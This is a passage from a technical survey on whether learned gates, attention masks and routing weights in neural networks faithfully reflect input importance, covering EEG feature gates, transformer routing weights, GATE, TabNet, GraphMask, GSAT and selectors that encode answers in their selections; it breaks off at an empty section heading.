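If a gate is zero for every input, the network has reached its accuracy without that message, so the message isn't needed to do the task that well. A gate that closes only for some inputs doesn't prove this, because it may depend on the sender's state, and its closing could then give the receiver information about the sender. A sigmoid never reaches exactly zero, so in practice one would have to fix the gate at zero and check that the accuracy holds. An open gate doesn't prove that the message is needed, as Li and colleagues' traffic forecasts showed.

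## Experiments that compare gates and routing weights with measured importance

The most direct comparison of gates with retrained ablation comes from neuroscience. In *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*, Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026) multiplied seven features of a simulated brain signal by learned gates. They also retrained the network without each feature and measured how much accuracy fell. The features whose removal reduced accuracy most tended to have the lowest gate scores.

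### Gates on seven features of a simulated signal

EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Deshmukh and colleagues simulate EEG recordings with the Jansen–Rit model, a set of equations for interacting populations of neurons in a small column of cortex. The network has to estimate four of the model's parameters from a recording: how strongly the populations are connected, how much input they receive, how fast they respond, and how strong the inhibition is. The true values are known because the recordings are simulated.

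The gated network works in four steps:

1. Take three seconds of noisy signal from five electrodes and compute the same seven features for each electrode.
2. Standardize each feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Average the features over the electrodes and pass all seven averages to a small network, which outputs one gate per feature.
4. Multiply each feature by its gate and pass the products to an estimator, which outputs a probability distribution over the four parameters.

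One version computes its gates with a sigmoid and the other with a softmax, so the second version's gates are attention weights as defined here. Both versions learn their gates from the prediction task alone, with no penalty on gate size. Deshmukh and colleagues trained each version with nine random seeds and drew new training simulations for every seed.

Accuracy here means R², the share of the variation in the true parameters that the estimates account for. A feature's gate score is its gate times the absolute value of the standardized feature, averaged over recordings. The table gives the scores with their ranks in brackets.

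| Feature | Drop in R² without it | Sigmoid gate score | Softmax gate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total signal power | 0.210 | 0.343 (7) | 0.094 (6) |
| Kurtosis | 0.042 | 0.349 (6) | 0.087 (7) |
| Skewness | 0.041 | 0.451 (4) | 0.123 (5) |
| Hjorth complexity | 0.041 | 0.471 (3) | 0.124 (4) |
| Hjorth mobility | 0.031 | 0.595 (1) | 0.126 (2) |
| Dominant frequency | 0.012 | 0.594 (2) | 0.132 (1) |
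| Spectral slope | 0.002 | 0.443 (5) | 0.124 (3) |

Removing total signal power costs five times as much accuracy as removing any other feature, yet its gate score is last with the sigmoid and second to last with the softmax. To compare the full rankings, Deshmukh and colleagues use Spearman's ρ, which depends on the difference *d* between each feature's two ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

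Spearman's ρ, like Kendall's τ, runs from −1 to 1. For the sigmoid column, the squared rank differences add up to 90, so ρ is 1 − 540/336, or −0.607. Deshmukh and colleagues calculate ρ for each seed and then average, which gives −0.607 for the sigmoid and −0.556 for the softmax. The correlation was negative in all nine seeds for both versions. Jain and Wallace's correlations with a BiLSTM were weak but positive, so the disagreement with measured importance is greater here.

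Poor training can't explain the result, because the network reaches an R² of 0.791 without gates, 0.792 with sigmoid gates and 0.761 with softmax gates. The two sets of gates also correlate fairly well with each other (ρ = 0.643), so they reflect something consistent.

The low rank of total signal power is firmer evidence than the overall correlation. Four of the other features have drops between 0.031 and 0.042, with a standard deviation of about 0.01 across seeds, so their order is uncertain. Excluding total signal power weakens ρ to −0.410 for both versions. Excluding dominant frequency as well weakens it to −0.300 for the sigmoid and −0.333 for the softmax.

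The negative correlation also depends on how the score combines gates with features. With the gates alone, ρ is only −0.298 for the sigmoid and −0.214 for the softmax. Standardizing gives every feature the same standard deviation, but not the same average absolute value. For example, a standardized feature that is 1 or −1 equally often has an average absolute value of 1, while one that is 0 in 90% of recordings and otherwise 3.16 or −3.16 equally often has an average of 0.32. With identical gates, the first would score about three times as high as the second. Part of the negative correlation may therefore come from how the features' values are distributed. The rest comes from the gates, since the correlation stays negative when the score leaves out the features' sizes.

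The softmax scores are also nearly equal. Equal weights of 1/7 on normally distributed features would give every feature a score of 0.114, and all the actual scores are within about 25% of that. On average, then, the softmax version hardly selects among the features, and its ranking depends on small differences.

### Which network the ablations describe

Deshmukh and colleagues call retrained ablation the gold standard and compare the gates of one network with the ablations of another. Their appendix lists 90 training runs, with nine seeds for each of three configurations (no gates, sigmoid gates and softmax gates) and each of seven ablations, so they can have ablated only one configuration. The paper doesn't name it, but all the evidence suggests it was the network without gates.

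The ablations therefore measure how much the task needs each feature, not how much the gated networks rely on it. The difference could be large here because some of the features can substitute for each other. Doubling a recording's amplitude would change total signal power but not the other six features, as usually defined, so total signal power is the only measure of the signal's strength and no other feature can replace it. Dominant frequency, Hjorth mobility and spectral slope all describe which frequencies the signal contains, so a network retrained without one of them can use the other two. A gated network might rely heavily on dominant frequency even though a retrained one could do the task without it.

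Occluding features in the gated network would settle this. The features are standardized, so setting one to zero would replace it with its average. If total signal power still ranked as most important, the gates would be misleading about which features their own network uses. If dominant frequency and Hjorth mobility ranked highest, the gates would be faithful to the network but would not show which features are necessary for the task.

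Deshmukh and colleagues call the gate "plausible but not faithful", partly because its rankings were consistent across seeds. Consistency across seeds doesn't make an explanation plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, and showing that the gate is unfaithful would require testing the gated network.

They also write that the study doesn't establish what the gate tracked instead of importance. One possible explanation is scaling. The sigmoid score for Hjorth mobility is 1.7 times the score for total signal power, and the estimator could cancel a difference of that size by using larger weights for power. The study doesn't examine those weights, so the result is consistent with the rescaling argument but doesn't confirm it. Total signal power could also influence the estimate by changing the gates on other features, even if its own gate were small, because the small network that computes the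 gates receives all seven features.

These gates apply to features, not to the edges of a graph. Each gate multiplies its feature before the estimator combines the features, so the gate can't reflect other inputs that an encoder has already mixed in. In that respect, these gates should be easier to interpret than edge gates in a deep layer. But the estimator has separate weights for each feature, so it can offset a small gate more freely than a graph network whose edges share one message matrix.

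### Routing weights over earlier layers

*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) tests the same trained language models whose weights it reports. The models use Block Attention Residuals, a design that changes how a transformer's layers pass information to each other. Normally each layer adds its output to a running total, so every earlier output counts equally. The new design instead gives each sublayer a weighted sum of earlier states. A softmax produces the weights, which Javadov calls routing weights.

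To save memory, the network combines finished layers into blocks and keeps one summary of each. Javadov sorts the sources available to a sublayer into four groups: the token embeddings (the word vectors that enter the first layer), the most recently finished block, older blocks, and the unfinished block. To remove a group, he sets its weights to zero and rescales the remaining weights, as Serrano and Smith did with hidden states.

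The test uses 200 short prompts that pair names with words, and the model must give the word paired with one of the names. The model has 0.6 billion parameters and picks the right word from four options in 54% of the prompts. The table compares each group's average weight with how far the log-probability of the right answer falls when Javadov removes the group. He does this separately for the attention sublayers, which move information between tokens, and the feed-forward sublayers, which process each token on its own.

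| Source | Attention: weight | Attention: drop | Feed-forward: weight | Feed-forward: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 0.195 | 0.130 | 0.228 | 6.382 |
| Most recently finished block | 0.099 | 0.016 | 0.085 | 0.064 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.885 | 0.083 | −0.193 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.444 | 0.603 | 1.254 |

In the feed-forward sublayers, the embeddings get less than half the weight of the current block, but removing them has five times the effect. Removing the embeddings lowers the log-probability of the right answer by 6.382, compared with 1.254 for the current block. If the logarithms are natural, the right answer becomes about 590 times less likely in the first case and 3.5 times less likely in the second. The most recently finished block gets almost a tenth of the weight, but removing it has no detectable effect. Javadov describes this as a sharp dissociation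 between weight and causal importance.

The weights predict the order of the effects much better than their sizes. In each kind of sublayer, the weights rank the four groups correctly except for swapping the top two. Across all eight combinations of sublayer kind and group, ρ between weight and drop is 0.74. The four combinations with a sizable effect have the four largest weights, but in reverse order. The weights would therefore have been useful for choosing which sources to test, but a poor guide to which mattered most.

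Averaging over layers may cause part of the mismatch. The whole effect of the embeddings comes from the first third of the layers, and in the first four layers the only sources are the embeddings and the current block, so the embeddings' weight could be much higher there than its overall average of 0.228. Javadov also averages the weights only at the final token and only for prompts that the model answers correctly, while the removals seem to apply at every token. The weights might match measured importance more closely if the two were compared layer by layer and token by token.

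Javadov also notes that a source with no measurable effect may carry information that other sources can supply. He tested only one model trained this way, on one artificial task.

His control model makes a different point. He took a transformer trained with ordinary running totals and loaded it into the new design, with the routing weights set by a fixed rule. The weight on the current block is then

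$$\frac{e^{3}}{S - 1 + e^{3}}$$

where *S* is the number of sources. It falls from 0.953 with two sources to 0.742 with eight, whatever the prompt contains, and averages 0.840. Removing the current block lowered the log-probability by 8.24, while removing any other group changed it by at most 0.02.

In this model, removing the source with the largest weight has by far the largest effect, even though training never changed the weights. The weights correctly describe where the model's information comes from, but they would be the same for any prompt. Agreement between the weights and the effects of removal therefore doesn't show that the weights reflect anything learned about the input.

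### Learning when to ignore the neighbors

Some experiments support learned weights as explanations, using tasks where the experimenters know which inputs matter. *GATE* (Mustafa and Burkholz, 2024) tests whether a graph attention network can learn to ignore a node's neighbors when they are useless. It examines the weight each node gives itself, where 1 means the node ignores its neighbors and 0 means it uses only them.

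In the first task, each node's own features directly encode its class, and classes are assigned at random, so neighbors add only noise. The table shows test accuracy in percent for GATv2, the later graph attention network introduced above, and for GATE, Mustafa and Burkholz's modification of it.

| Graph | Layers | GATv2 | GATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora citations, 7 classes | 1 | 99.8 | 100 |
| Cora citations, 7 classes | 2 | 52.8 | 99.9 |
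| Cora citations, 7 classes | 5 | 32.1 | 99.9 |
| Random graph, 8 classes | 1 | 98.4 | 99.2 |
| Random graph, 8 classes | 2 | 94.8 | 99.6 |
| Random graph, 8 classes | 5 | 26.0 | 100 |

GATE learns self-weights near 1 and solves the task at any depth. GATv2 nearly does the same with one layer, but with more layers it keeps mixing in the neighbors and fails.

The reason is how the two networks compute scores. In a simple version of GATv2 with one feature per node, the score between nodes *u* and *v* is $a(x_u + x_v)$ when both features are positive, and node *v*'s score for itself is $2ax_v$. Suppose $x_u = 1$, $x_v = 3$ and $a = 1$. At node *v*, the neighbor's score is 4 and the node's own score is 6, so the neighbor gets a weight of 0.12. At node *u*, the neighbor's score is also 4 but the node's own score is 2, so the neighbor gets 0.88. Changing the sign of *a* swaps these two weights,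 so this version can't give the neighbor a low weight at both nodes.

GATE learns one number for scores between neighbors and another for a node's score for itself. If these are −1 and 1, the scores are −4 for the neighbor and 6 for the node itself at *v*, and −4 and 2 at *u*, so both neighbors get weights below 0.003. With many features, GATv2 could reach a similar result, but only with very large attention parameters. Mustafa and Burkholz derive a conservation law that keeps those parameters from growing that large during training in a network with several layers.

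The GATv2 result shows that a large weight doesn't always mean the task needs that input. The neighbors have substantial weights because the network couldn't learn to bring them near zero. Its low accuracy suggests that it does use the neighbors and that they make its predictions worse, so the weights may still correctly describe which inputs the network uses.

The second task is the opposite, with classes that depend mostly on a node's neighbors. Mustafa and Burkholz give the nodes random features, pass them through a random attention network without self-weights, and divide the nodes into two classes by the output. A node's own features still have some influence, since after two rounds they come back to it through its neighbors. When the random network had three layers, GATE networks with four and five layers used neighbors in exactly three layers. GATv2 couldn't turn off the neighbors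 in any layer. GATE was also more accurate than GATv2, at 89.0% against 75.9% for four-layer networks.

This is good evidence that GATE's self-weights are meaningful, because the number of layers that use neighbors could easily have been wrong. But the self-weights measure only how much a node takes from all its neighbors together, so this result doesn't show whether the weights on individual neighbors rank them correctly.

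On real graphs, the true importance of a node's neighbors is unknown, so Mustafa and Burkholz compare GATE's self-weights with how often neighbors belong to the same class. That measure is 0.05 on Roman-Empire, where the self-weights are mostly near 1, and 0.68 on Minesweeper, where they are lower. This is the pattern expected if neighbors of the same class are the useful ones, but neighbors from other classes can be informative too.

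Their accuracy results allow a better check because they also trained a network that never sees the neighbors, which is equivalent to removing every edge and retraining. On Minesweeper, this network scores 50.7, where guessing would score 50, and GATE scores 66.1. On Roman-Empire, it classifies 65.1% of nodes correctly, and GATE classifies 75.6%. Neighbors are therefore essential on Minesweeper but only helpful on Roman-Empire, as the self-weights suggest. However, the two datasets use different accuracy measures, and this check concerns what the task needs rather than what GATE relies on.

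### TabNet's masks on known features

Tables of data allow a similar test for individual inputs. Arık and Pfister (2019), in *TabNet*, describe a network that makes its prediction in several steps and selects a few columns of the table at each one. It multiplies the columns by a mask of attention weights, which it computes with sparsemax instead of softmax:

$$\alpha_t = \max(s_t - c,\ 0)$$

Sparsemax sets the threshold *c* so that the weights sum to one. For scores of 1, 0.6 and 0, the threshold is 0.3 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Softmax would give 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18. Sparsemax can therefore remove an input completely, and an extra penalty on spread-out masks makes this more likely.

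Arık and Pfister score a column by multiplying its mask weight at each step by the size of that step's output, adding up the results over the steps, and rescaling the scores to sum to one across columns. This gives little weight to steps that add little to the prediction, whereas a plain average over layers would weight every layer equally.

"TabNet: Attentive Interpretable Tabular Learning" tests the model's importance scores on artificial datasets where only some columns determine the answer. In one dataset, the answer depends on columns 3 to 6, and the scores for the other columns are almost all zero. In another, column 11 decides whether the answer depends on columns 1 and 2 or on columns 3 to 6. TabNet uses one mask for column 11 and gives almost no weight to the columns outside both groups.

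The second result is harder to achieve because the relevant columns change from row to row. But Arık and Pfister count only the columns outside both groups as irrelevant, even though one of the groups is also irrelevant for any given row. They show these results as images of the masks and don't report how often the selection was correct. The images also come from networks trained on 10 million rows, because these gave sharper masks than the 10,000 rows used for the accuracy comparisons. Most real tables are much closer to the smaller size.

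*InterpreTabNet* (2024) reports a less favorable result for TabNet. On artificial data where four features determine the answer, TabNet's masks highlighted those features less than the masks of the paper's modified TabNet did. This is weak evidence of a general failure, because the comparison is again visual and comes from a paper proposing a competing method. But it suggests that TabNet's success depends on the data and the training.

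Results on real data are mixed too. Arık and Pfister list TabNet's ranking of 12 features for predicting income from census records beside the ranking from SHAP, a widely used attribution method. They describe TabNet's ranking as consistent with those of established methods. The rank correlation (ρ) between the two published rankings is 0.64. Both put age first, but SHAP puts marital status second and TabNet puts it ninth. A relationship column that includes "husband" and "wife" carries much of the same information as marital status, so the methods may be dividing importance differently between the two columns. Deshmukh and colleagues cite a later survey by Borisov and colleagues that found little agreement between learned masks and a version of SHAP on the same dataset.

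### Skipping computation where gates are low

Ranking by gate value is useful to engineers because a network runs faster if it skips work that hardly affects the result. In *What Layers When*, Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) added sigmoid gates to the output of every attention and feed-forward sublayer in a language model. During training, they penalized large gate values and gradually increased the amount of computation the model skipped. At each layer, the tokens with the lowest average gate values skip the computation and keep their old vectors.

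On two benchmarks that require written answers, the gated 1-billion-parameter model scored 23.5% with no skipping and 22.1% when it skipped 15% of the computation. An ordinary version of the model scored 31.0%, and skipping the same amount at random reduced that to 1.7%. Skipping what the gates mark as unimportant therefore does little damage. But the comparison with random skipping may exaggerate how well the gates rank importance, because the gated model was trained with skipped layers. Random skipping in the gated model would be a fairer baseline.

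In another experiment, Laitenberger and colleagues froze a trained model and learned only the gates, so the rest of the network couldn't enlarge its weights to make up for small gates. Accuracy fell from 26.8% to 14.9% even when no computation was skipped, and they conclude that the model has to adapt to its gates. But when 15% of the computation was skipped, the frozen model lost 15% of its accuracy and the adapted model lost 13%. When 30% was skipped, the frozen model lost clearly more on multiple-choice benchmarks. So when little computation is skipped, the gates seem to rank tokens about as well even if the model can't adapt.

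### Why some weights match importance

One difference between these cases is whether useless inputs do harm. On the dataset where only columns 3 to 6 matter, a network that used every column had a 0.789 chance of ranking a positive example above a negative one. A network given only the relevant columns had a 0.873 chance, so TabNet could predict better by shutting out the others. In GATE's first task, mixing in the neighbors ruined the prediction. The EEG network was as accurate without gates as with sigmoid gates, so training put little pressure on the gates to become selective. The EEG gates were therefore poor candidates for an explanation under Wiegreffe and Pinter's rule that attention isn't an explanation if the network doesn't need it.

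The networks also differ in how easily later weights can undo the selection. Later weights can't restore an input that TabNet has multiplied by exactly zero. GATE uses the same matrix to transform a node's own vector and its neighbors' vectors, so it can't offset a small self-weight with a larger matrix for the node's own features. The EEG estimator has neither restriction, so later weights can undo its selection more easily.

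TabNet and GATE also had the easier task of separating relevant inputs from irrelevant ones, while the EEG gates had to rank seven features, six of which had a measurable effect. This can't be the whole explanation, because both versions of the EEG gates scored spectral slope, the one feature without a measurable effect, higher than total signal power.

How much a gate's weights vary between inputs can depend on the surrounding network. *Backbone-Conditional Behavior of Modality Gating in Multi-Modal Prostate MRI Segmentation* (2026) tests the same softmax gate over three kinds of scan in two different networks. The average weights were similar, but their standard deviation across patients was 0.003 in one network and 0.037 in the other. In the first network, every patient would get nearly the same weights, so the weights couldn't explain why the network treated two patients differently.

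Weights that vary with the input may still be hard to interpret. *Segregate, Refine, Integrate* (2026) removed the video input from a network that judges sentiment from text, sound and video. The gates on video closed and those on sound opened, although nobody had trained them to do so. The gates evidently respond to which inputs are present, but this doesn't show how much each input matters. Testing that would require measuring how removing an input changes the prediction.

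*PQFA* (2026) interprets the gates in a network that combines text with images as routing weights between two mixed streams, not as measures of how important the original text and image are. The gates tend to give the image stream more weight, but the two streams have already exchanged information by then, so text can be crucial despite a lower gate.

An experimenter could test the first of these explanations quickly with the EEG setup, since each training run takes about three minutes on a laptop. They could add several features of pure noise and train on far fewer simulations, so that using the noise would reduce accuracy. If the gates on the noise closed while total signal power still scored low, this would show that the gates can reject useless features but can't rank useful ones.

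## Gates trained to select the inputs that matter

The EEG gates were trained only to improve predictions, and nothing in that training required them to rank the features. Other researchers train gates to pick out the inputs that matter. Some add gates to a finished network and train only the gates. Others train a selector together with a predictor that receives only what the selector lets through. This second design has a serious weakness, because the predictor can adapt to the way the selector chooses.

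### Masks fitted to a finished network

Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, introduce GraphMask, which finds messages that a trained graph network can do without. It works in five steps:

1. Run the trained network on a graph and record every node state and message.
2. For each edge in each layer, give the sender's state, the receiver's state and the message to a small mask network, which outputs a gate *z* between 0 and 1.
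3. Replace the message *m* with $z\,m + (1 - z)\,b$, where *b* is a learned vector that all the edges in a layer share.
4. Recompute the node states and the prediction from these new messages.
5. Adjust the mask network and *b* to close as many gates as possible while the prediction stays nearly the same.

In symbols, training solves

$$\min \sum_{k} \sum_{(u,v)} \mathbf{1}\big[z_{uv}^{(k)} \neq 0\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D\big[f(G), f(G_z)\big] \le \epsilon$$

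where $f(G)$ is the original output, $f(G_z)$ is the output with the new messages, and *D* measures how much they differ. Like Jain and Wallace's adversarial search, GraphMask holds the output nearly fixed, but it looks for as many zeros as possible.

The sum counts every gate above zero as open, even a gate of 0.01, because a later layer could amplify the 1% of the message that gets through. A plain count provides no gradient for training, so Schlichtkrull and colleagues draw the gates from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 but also allows values between 0 and 1. The trained gates end up close to 0 or 1.

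The replacement vector *b* helps preserve the scale of a node's summed messages. Suppose a node adds up ten messages, one informative and nine that always equal 1. Deleting the nine would lower the sum by 9, which could give later layers a value that never occurred in training. Replacing them with *b* = 1 leaves the sum unchanged. Since *b* is the same for every graph, it can't carry information about the current one.

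### Tests against known answers

To test GraphMask, Schlichtkrull and colleagues built a task where they knew which edges a network had to use. Colored edges connect a central node to 6 to 12 neighbors, and the network must predict whether one given color occurs more often than another. Their one-layer network was always right, so it must have counted both colors, and a faithful explanation should keep all the edges of those two colors and no others. In the table, precision is the percentage of kept edges that have one of the two colors, and recall is the percentage of edges in those colors that the method keeps.

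| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | 100.0 | 16.7 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 |
| GraphMask, gates fitted to each graph separately | 96.7 | 26.2 |
| GraphMask | 98.8 | 100.0 |

Erasure search looks for the smallest set of edges that preserves the prediction on one graph. Suppose a network predicts whether a graph has more edges of one color than of a second. If the answer is "yes", a single edge of the first color is enough. If it is "no", the search can drop every edge, because zero isn't more than zero. The results preserve every prediction but don't show that the network counts edges. GraphMask fails in much the same way when it fits the gates to each graph separately. The full method uses one mask network for all graphs, and that network doesn't take the final prediction as input.

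On real tasks, nobody knows which edges are correct, so Schlichtkrull and colleagues checked the results by removing edges. One network they tested answers questions by passing messages between mentions of people and things in several documents. Keeping only the 27% of edges that GraphMask selected lowered accuracy by 0.4%. Just over half of those edges were in the first of the three layers. Removing all the edges in the first layer lowered accuracy by 26%, while removing those in the last lowered it by 7%. GNNExplainer had assigned only 4.3% of its total importance to the first layer.

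Schlichtkrull and colleagues also studied Marcheggiani and Titov's network, which labels the roles of words in a sentence, such as who did what. It already has a sigmoid gate on every message, and Bresson and Laurent took their edge gate from it. The gates have a mean of 0.16 and a standard deviation of 0.07. Dropping every message whose gate was more than one standard deviation below the mean removed 42% of the edges and lowered the F1 score by 16.1%. GraphMask masked 96% of the messages in the best version of the network and lowered the score by only 0.62%. Schlichtkrull and colleagues conclude that the network's own gates scale messages instead of showing how much each one contributes.

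The comparison is somewhat uneven, because GraphMask replaces the dropped messages with a learned vector. There is also no figure for dropping 42% of the messages at random, so the original gates may still rank messages better than chance. But a low gate value clearly did not mean that the network could do without the message.

### What a closed mask establishes

Closed GraphMask gates remove whole messages from a network that can no longer adapt. If the prediction stays the same, the network can make it without the contents of any of those messages. An ordinary gate of 0.05 doesn't support this conclusion, because it lets part of the message through and the network may have learned to compensate for the rest.

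A closed gate in GraphMask shows that the network can do without a message when it has the ones that remain. Schlichtkrull and colleagues go further and say that the masked edges don't influence the prediction. That doesn't follow if two messages carry the same information and either one is enough, because GraphMask can then close one gate and leave the other open even though the network treats the two alike.

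### Random gates with an information penalty

Graph stochastic attention (GSAT) is the best-known selector for graphs that trains together with its predictor. In *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, Miao, Liu and Li (2022) call GSAT's values attention, but the values are gates in the sense used here because they don't have to sum to one.

A graph network first encodes the whole graph. For each edge, a small network with a sigmoid turns the states of the two nodes into a probability *p*. In each training pass, the edge stays with probability *p* and otherwise disappears, and the graph network makes its prediction from the edges that remain. Training minimizes the prediction error plus a multiple β of the penalty

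$$\sum_{(u,v)} \left[ p_{uv} \ln \frac{p_{uv}}{r} + (1 - p_{uv}) \ln \frac{1 - p_{uv}}{1 - r} \right]$$

Miao and colleagues usually set *r* to 0.7. The penalty on an edge is then 0 at *p* = 0.7, 0.12 at 0.9, 0.36 at 1 and 1.20 at 0. An edge that makes no difference to accuracy settles at 0.7, while one that must be present every time for accurate predictions moves toward 1. They rank the edges by *p* and take the highest as the explanation. In a heatmap of the raw values, useless edges would look fairly bright.

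The randomness limits the rescaling described earlier, because later weights cannot restore a message in the passes where it is missing. In Miao and colleagues' ablations, replacing the random gates with fixed ones hurt results the most.

GSAT was tested on tasks with a known pattern, such as the nitro and amino groups that mark mutagenic molecules. The table gives the chance, in percent, that an edge in the pattern scores higher than one outside it.

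| Dataset | Known pattern | GNNExplainer | GraphMask | GSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | House or ring shape | 67.4 | 92.5 | 98.7 |
| Mutag | Nitro and amino groups | 62.0 | 62.2 | 99.6 |
| MNIST-75sp | Pixels of a digit | 59.0 | 73.1 | 83.4 |

Adding GSAT hardly changed the accuracy of the underlying network on most tasks. On digits, for example, accuracy went from 95.7% to 96.2%.

The table's scores aren't directly comparable because the methods explain different networks. GNNExplainer and GraphMask explain a network trained without a selector, while GSAT trains a different network and explains that one. All the scores measure how well an explanation matches the task's known pattern, rather than how well it matches what the network relies on. The network trained without a selector may use atoms outside the nitro and amino groups, and if it does, a faithful explanation of it should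 score badly.

### Averaging before or after the prediction

GSAT's edge probabilities determine how likely every possible subgraph is, so the prediction should be the average prediction over all of them. Computing that average is impractical because each added edge doubles the number of subgraphs. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024) report in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?* that GSAT and similar designs instead run the predictor once on a soft subgraph, where each message is multiplied by its edge's probability.

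The two calculations can give different results. Suppose a bond has a probability of 0.5, one random draw decides both of its directions, and a signal travels from an atom across the bond and back in two rounds. The whole signal returns in half of the sampled graphs and none returns in the rest, so the average is 0.5. In the soft subgraph, the bond halves the signal in each direction, so 0.25 of it returns. Chen and colleagues prove that with more than one layer, even a network without non-linear functions can't match the average in general.

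They also tested how much the prediction depends on the gates. They replaced GSAT's gates with random ones, computed from scores with the same mean and spread as the learned scores, and measured the total variation distance between the original and new outputs. This test is similar to Jain and Wallace's shuffling test. On BA-2Motifs and Mutag, the replacement changed GSAT's output only a third to a half as much as it changed the output they got by averaging predictions over 10 or 100 sampled subgraphs.

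Chen and colleagues' remedy, GMT, trains the selector by sampling subgraphs and averaging the predictions. It then trains a new classifier on the selector's output. They report gains of up to 10% in interpretability and in generalization. But their test can't establish that the gates explain the predictions, because a selector that encodes the answer in its gates would also score well.

### When the choice carries the answer

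In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X, a selector with its own predictor, to pick one pixel from an image of a handwritten digit. The predictor then identified the digit from that pixel with 96.0% accuracy. One pixel's brightness can't distinguish ten digits that well. The selector had access to the whole image, so it could classify the digit itself and encode the answer in the pixel's position.

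Training encourages this. L2X limits the number of selected features, and a similar method called INVASE penalizes that number. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under such a penalty selects at most one feature. With many features, the pattern of selections can also encode how uncertain the answer is.

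A selector can also leave out an important feature without encoding the whole answer. In a hypothetical example from Jethani and colleagues, a model predicts deaths among patients with chest pain. Heart scans are the best guide when a patient's level of troponin is abnormal, a sign of heart injury, and a chest X-ray is more useful when the level is normal. The selector can use troponin to choose between the tests without ever selecting troponin itself. Training doesn't always produce this omission, since TabNet's masks included the deciding column in a similar artificial task.

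The same problem could arise with molecules. Suppose every molecule in a dataset contains both carbon and oxygen, half of the molecules are toxic, and a molecule is toxic exactly when it contains chlorine or bromine. The selector takes the whole molecule as input and sets the gate on one atom to 1 and the gates on all the others to 0.

| Atoms in the molecule | Selected atom | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
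| Carbon, oxygen, chlorine | Carbon | Toxic |
| Carbon, oxygen, bromine | Carbon | Toxic |
| Carbon, oxygen, nitrogen | Oxygen | Not toxic |

The predictor learns to output "toxic" for carbon and "not toxic" for oxygen, and it is always right. Carbon is in every molecule, so its presence can't distinguish the classes, but a chemist who saw the map would conclude that carbon made the first molecule toxic. The chlorine atom has a gate of 0, but deleting it from the input would change which atom is selected and therefore the prediction. Another network could make the same predictions by selecting oxygen for toxic molecules and carbon for non-toxic ones.

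These gates do well on tests that check only whether the gates affect the output. Moving the open gate from carbon to oxygen reverses the prediction, which meets Jain and Wallace's expectation that different weights should give different predictions.

The information penalty doesn't rule out the code either. Miao and colleagues prove that the true pattern maximizes

$$I(G_S; Y) - \beta \, I(G_S; G)$$

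when it determines the class and the class determines it in return. Here $G_S$ is the selected part of the graph *G*, *Y* is the class, and *I* is mutual information. In the example, the second condition fails because a toxic molecule may contain chlorine or bromine. If the two are equally common, an honest selector picks chlorine in a quarter of the molecules, bromine in another quarter and nothing in the rest. Its choice carries 1.5 bits of information about the molecule, of which 1 bit is about the class, so its score is 1 − 1.5β. The carbon-and-oxygen selector carries only the 1 bit about the class and scores 1 − β, which is higher. If chlorine were the only cause of toxicity, the two selectors would tie.

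Retraining a network on the selected inputs doesn't reveal the code, because the new network can learn it too. Jethani and colleagues instead propose EVAL-X, an evaluator trained on random subsets of the features to predict the class from any subset. It would predict a 50% chance of toxicity from a carbon atom alone, which would show that the selection was not a real reason for the prediction.

GraphMask is less exposed to this problem because its predictor stays fixed and can't learn a code. But a fixed predictor doesn't fully prevent the problem. In the color task, erasure search kept one edge for "yes" and none for "no". Sharing one mask network across graphs prevented this in a one-layer network. The color task doesn't test the later layers of deeper networks, where the node states may already contain the answer.

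### Graph explanations that do not explain

*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) proves that the carbon-and-oxygen solution is optimal for several published designs. Suppose every graph contains the same anchor set, with one node for each class. Suppose also that the graph determines the class and that the selector gives each node either the highest or the lowest possible score. Then a network can select the anchor node for the right class, read the class off that node, and reach the lowest possible expected loss. The theorem covers GSAT, a version of GMT and three other designs. If no single nodes can serve as anchors, a selector can also encode the class with groups of nodes or subgraphs.

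The theorem guarantees that such a solution exists, but not that training will find it. Azzolin and colleagues first produced one on purpose. They chose an irrelevant explanation for each class and added a term to the training objective that pushed the scores of the nodes in that explanation toward 1 and all other scores toward 0.

In their artificial dataset, the class depends on whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones, and every graph also has one green and one violet node with no edges. The planted explanations were the green node for one class and the violet node for the other. For images of digits, they used background pixels, and for movie reviews, a comma or full stop that they had added to every text. The table shows accuracy with ordinary training and with planted explanations, and how well the resulting explanations match the planted ones (an F1 score, where 100 is perfect).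 SMGNN is another design that the theorem covers.

| Dataset | GSAT, ordinary | GSAT, planted | Match | SMGNN, ordinary | SMGNN, planted | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored nodes | 100.0 | 99.1 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Digits | 94.7 | 93.8 | 93.6 | 89.9 | 95.3 | 94.9 |
| Mutagenic molecules | 80.6 | 79.6 | 95.0 | 79.2 | 78.2 | 94.9 |
| Movie reviews | 84.0 | 82.6 | 97.2 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 59.2 |

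The one poor match comes from a test set that differs from the training data. On data like the training set, the match was 96.5. Planting the explanations made SMGNN more accurate on digits. It also raised the accuracy on digits of DIR, which keeps a fixed share of the nodes and isn't covered by the theorem, from 41.8% to 94.7%. Without the planted explanations, these networks may have lost information that the code let them keep.

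A company that controls a network's training could use this method, like Pruthi and colleagues' attention penalty, to hide the network's use of a protected attribute. Azzolin and colleagues also used it to train networks that highlight the pattern a human would choose but rely on other inputs as well. High agreement with a known pattern, the measure that favored GSAT, therefore doesn't show that an explanation is faithful.

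### Tests that missed the planted explanations

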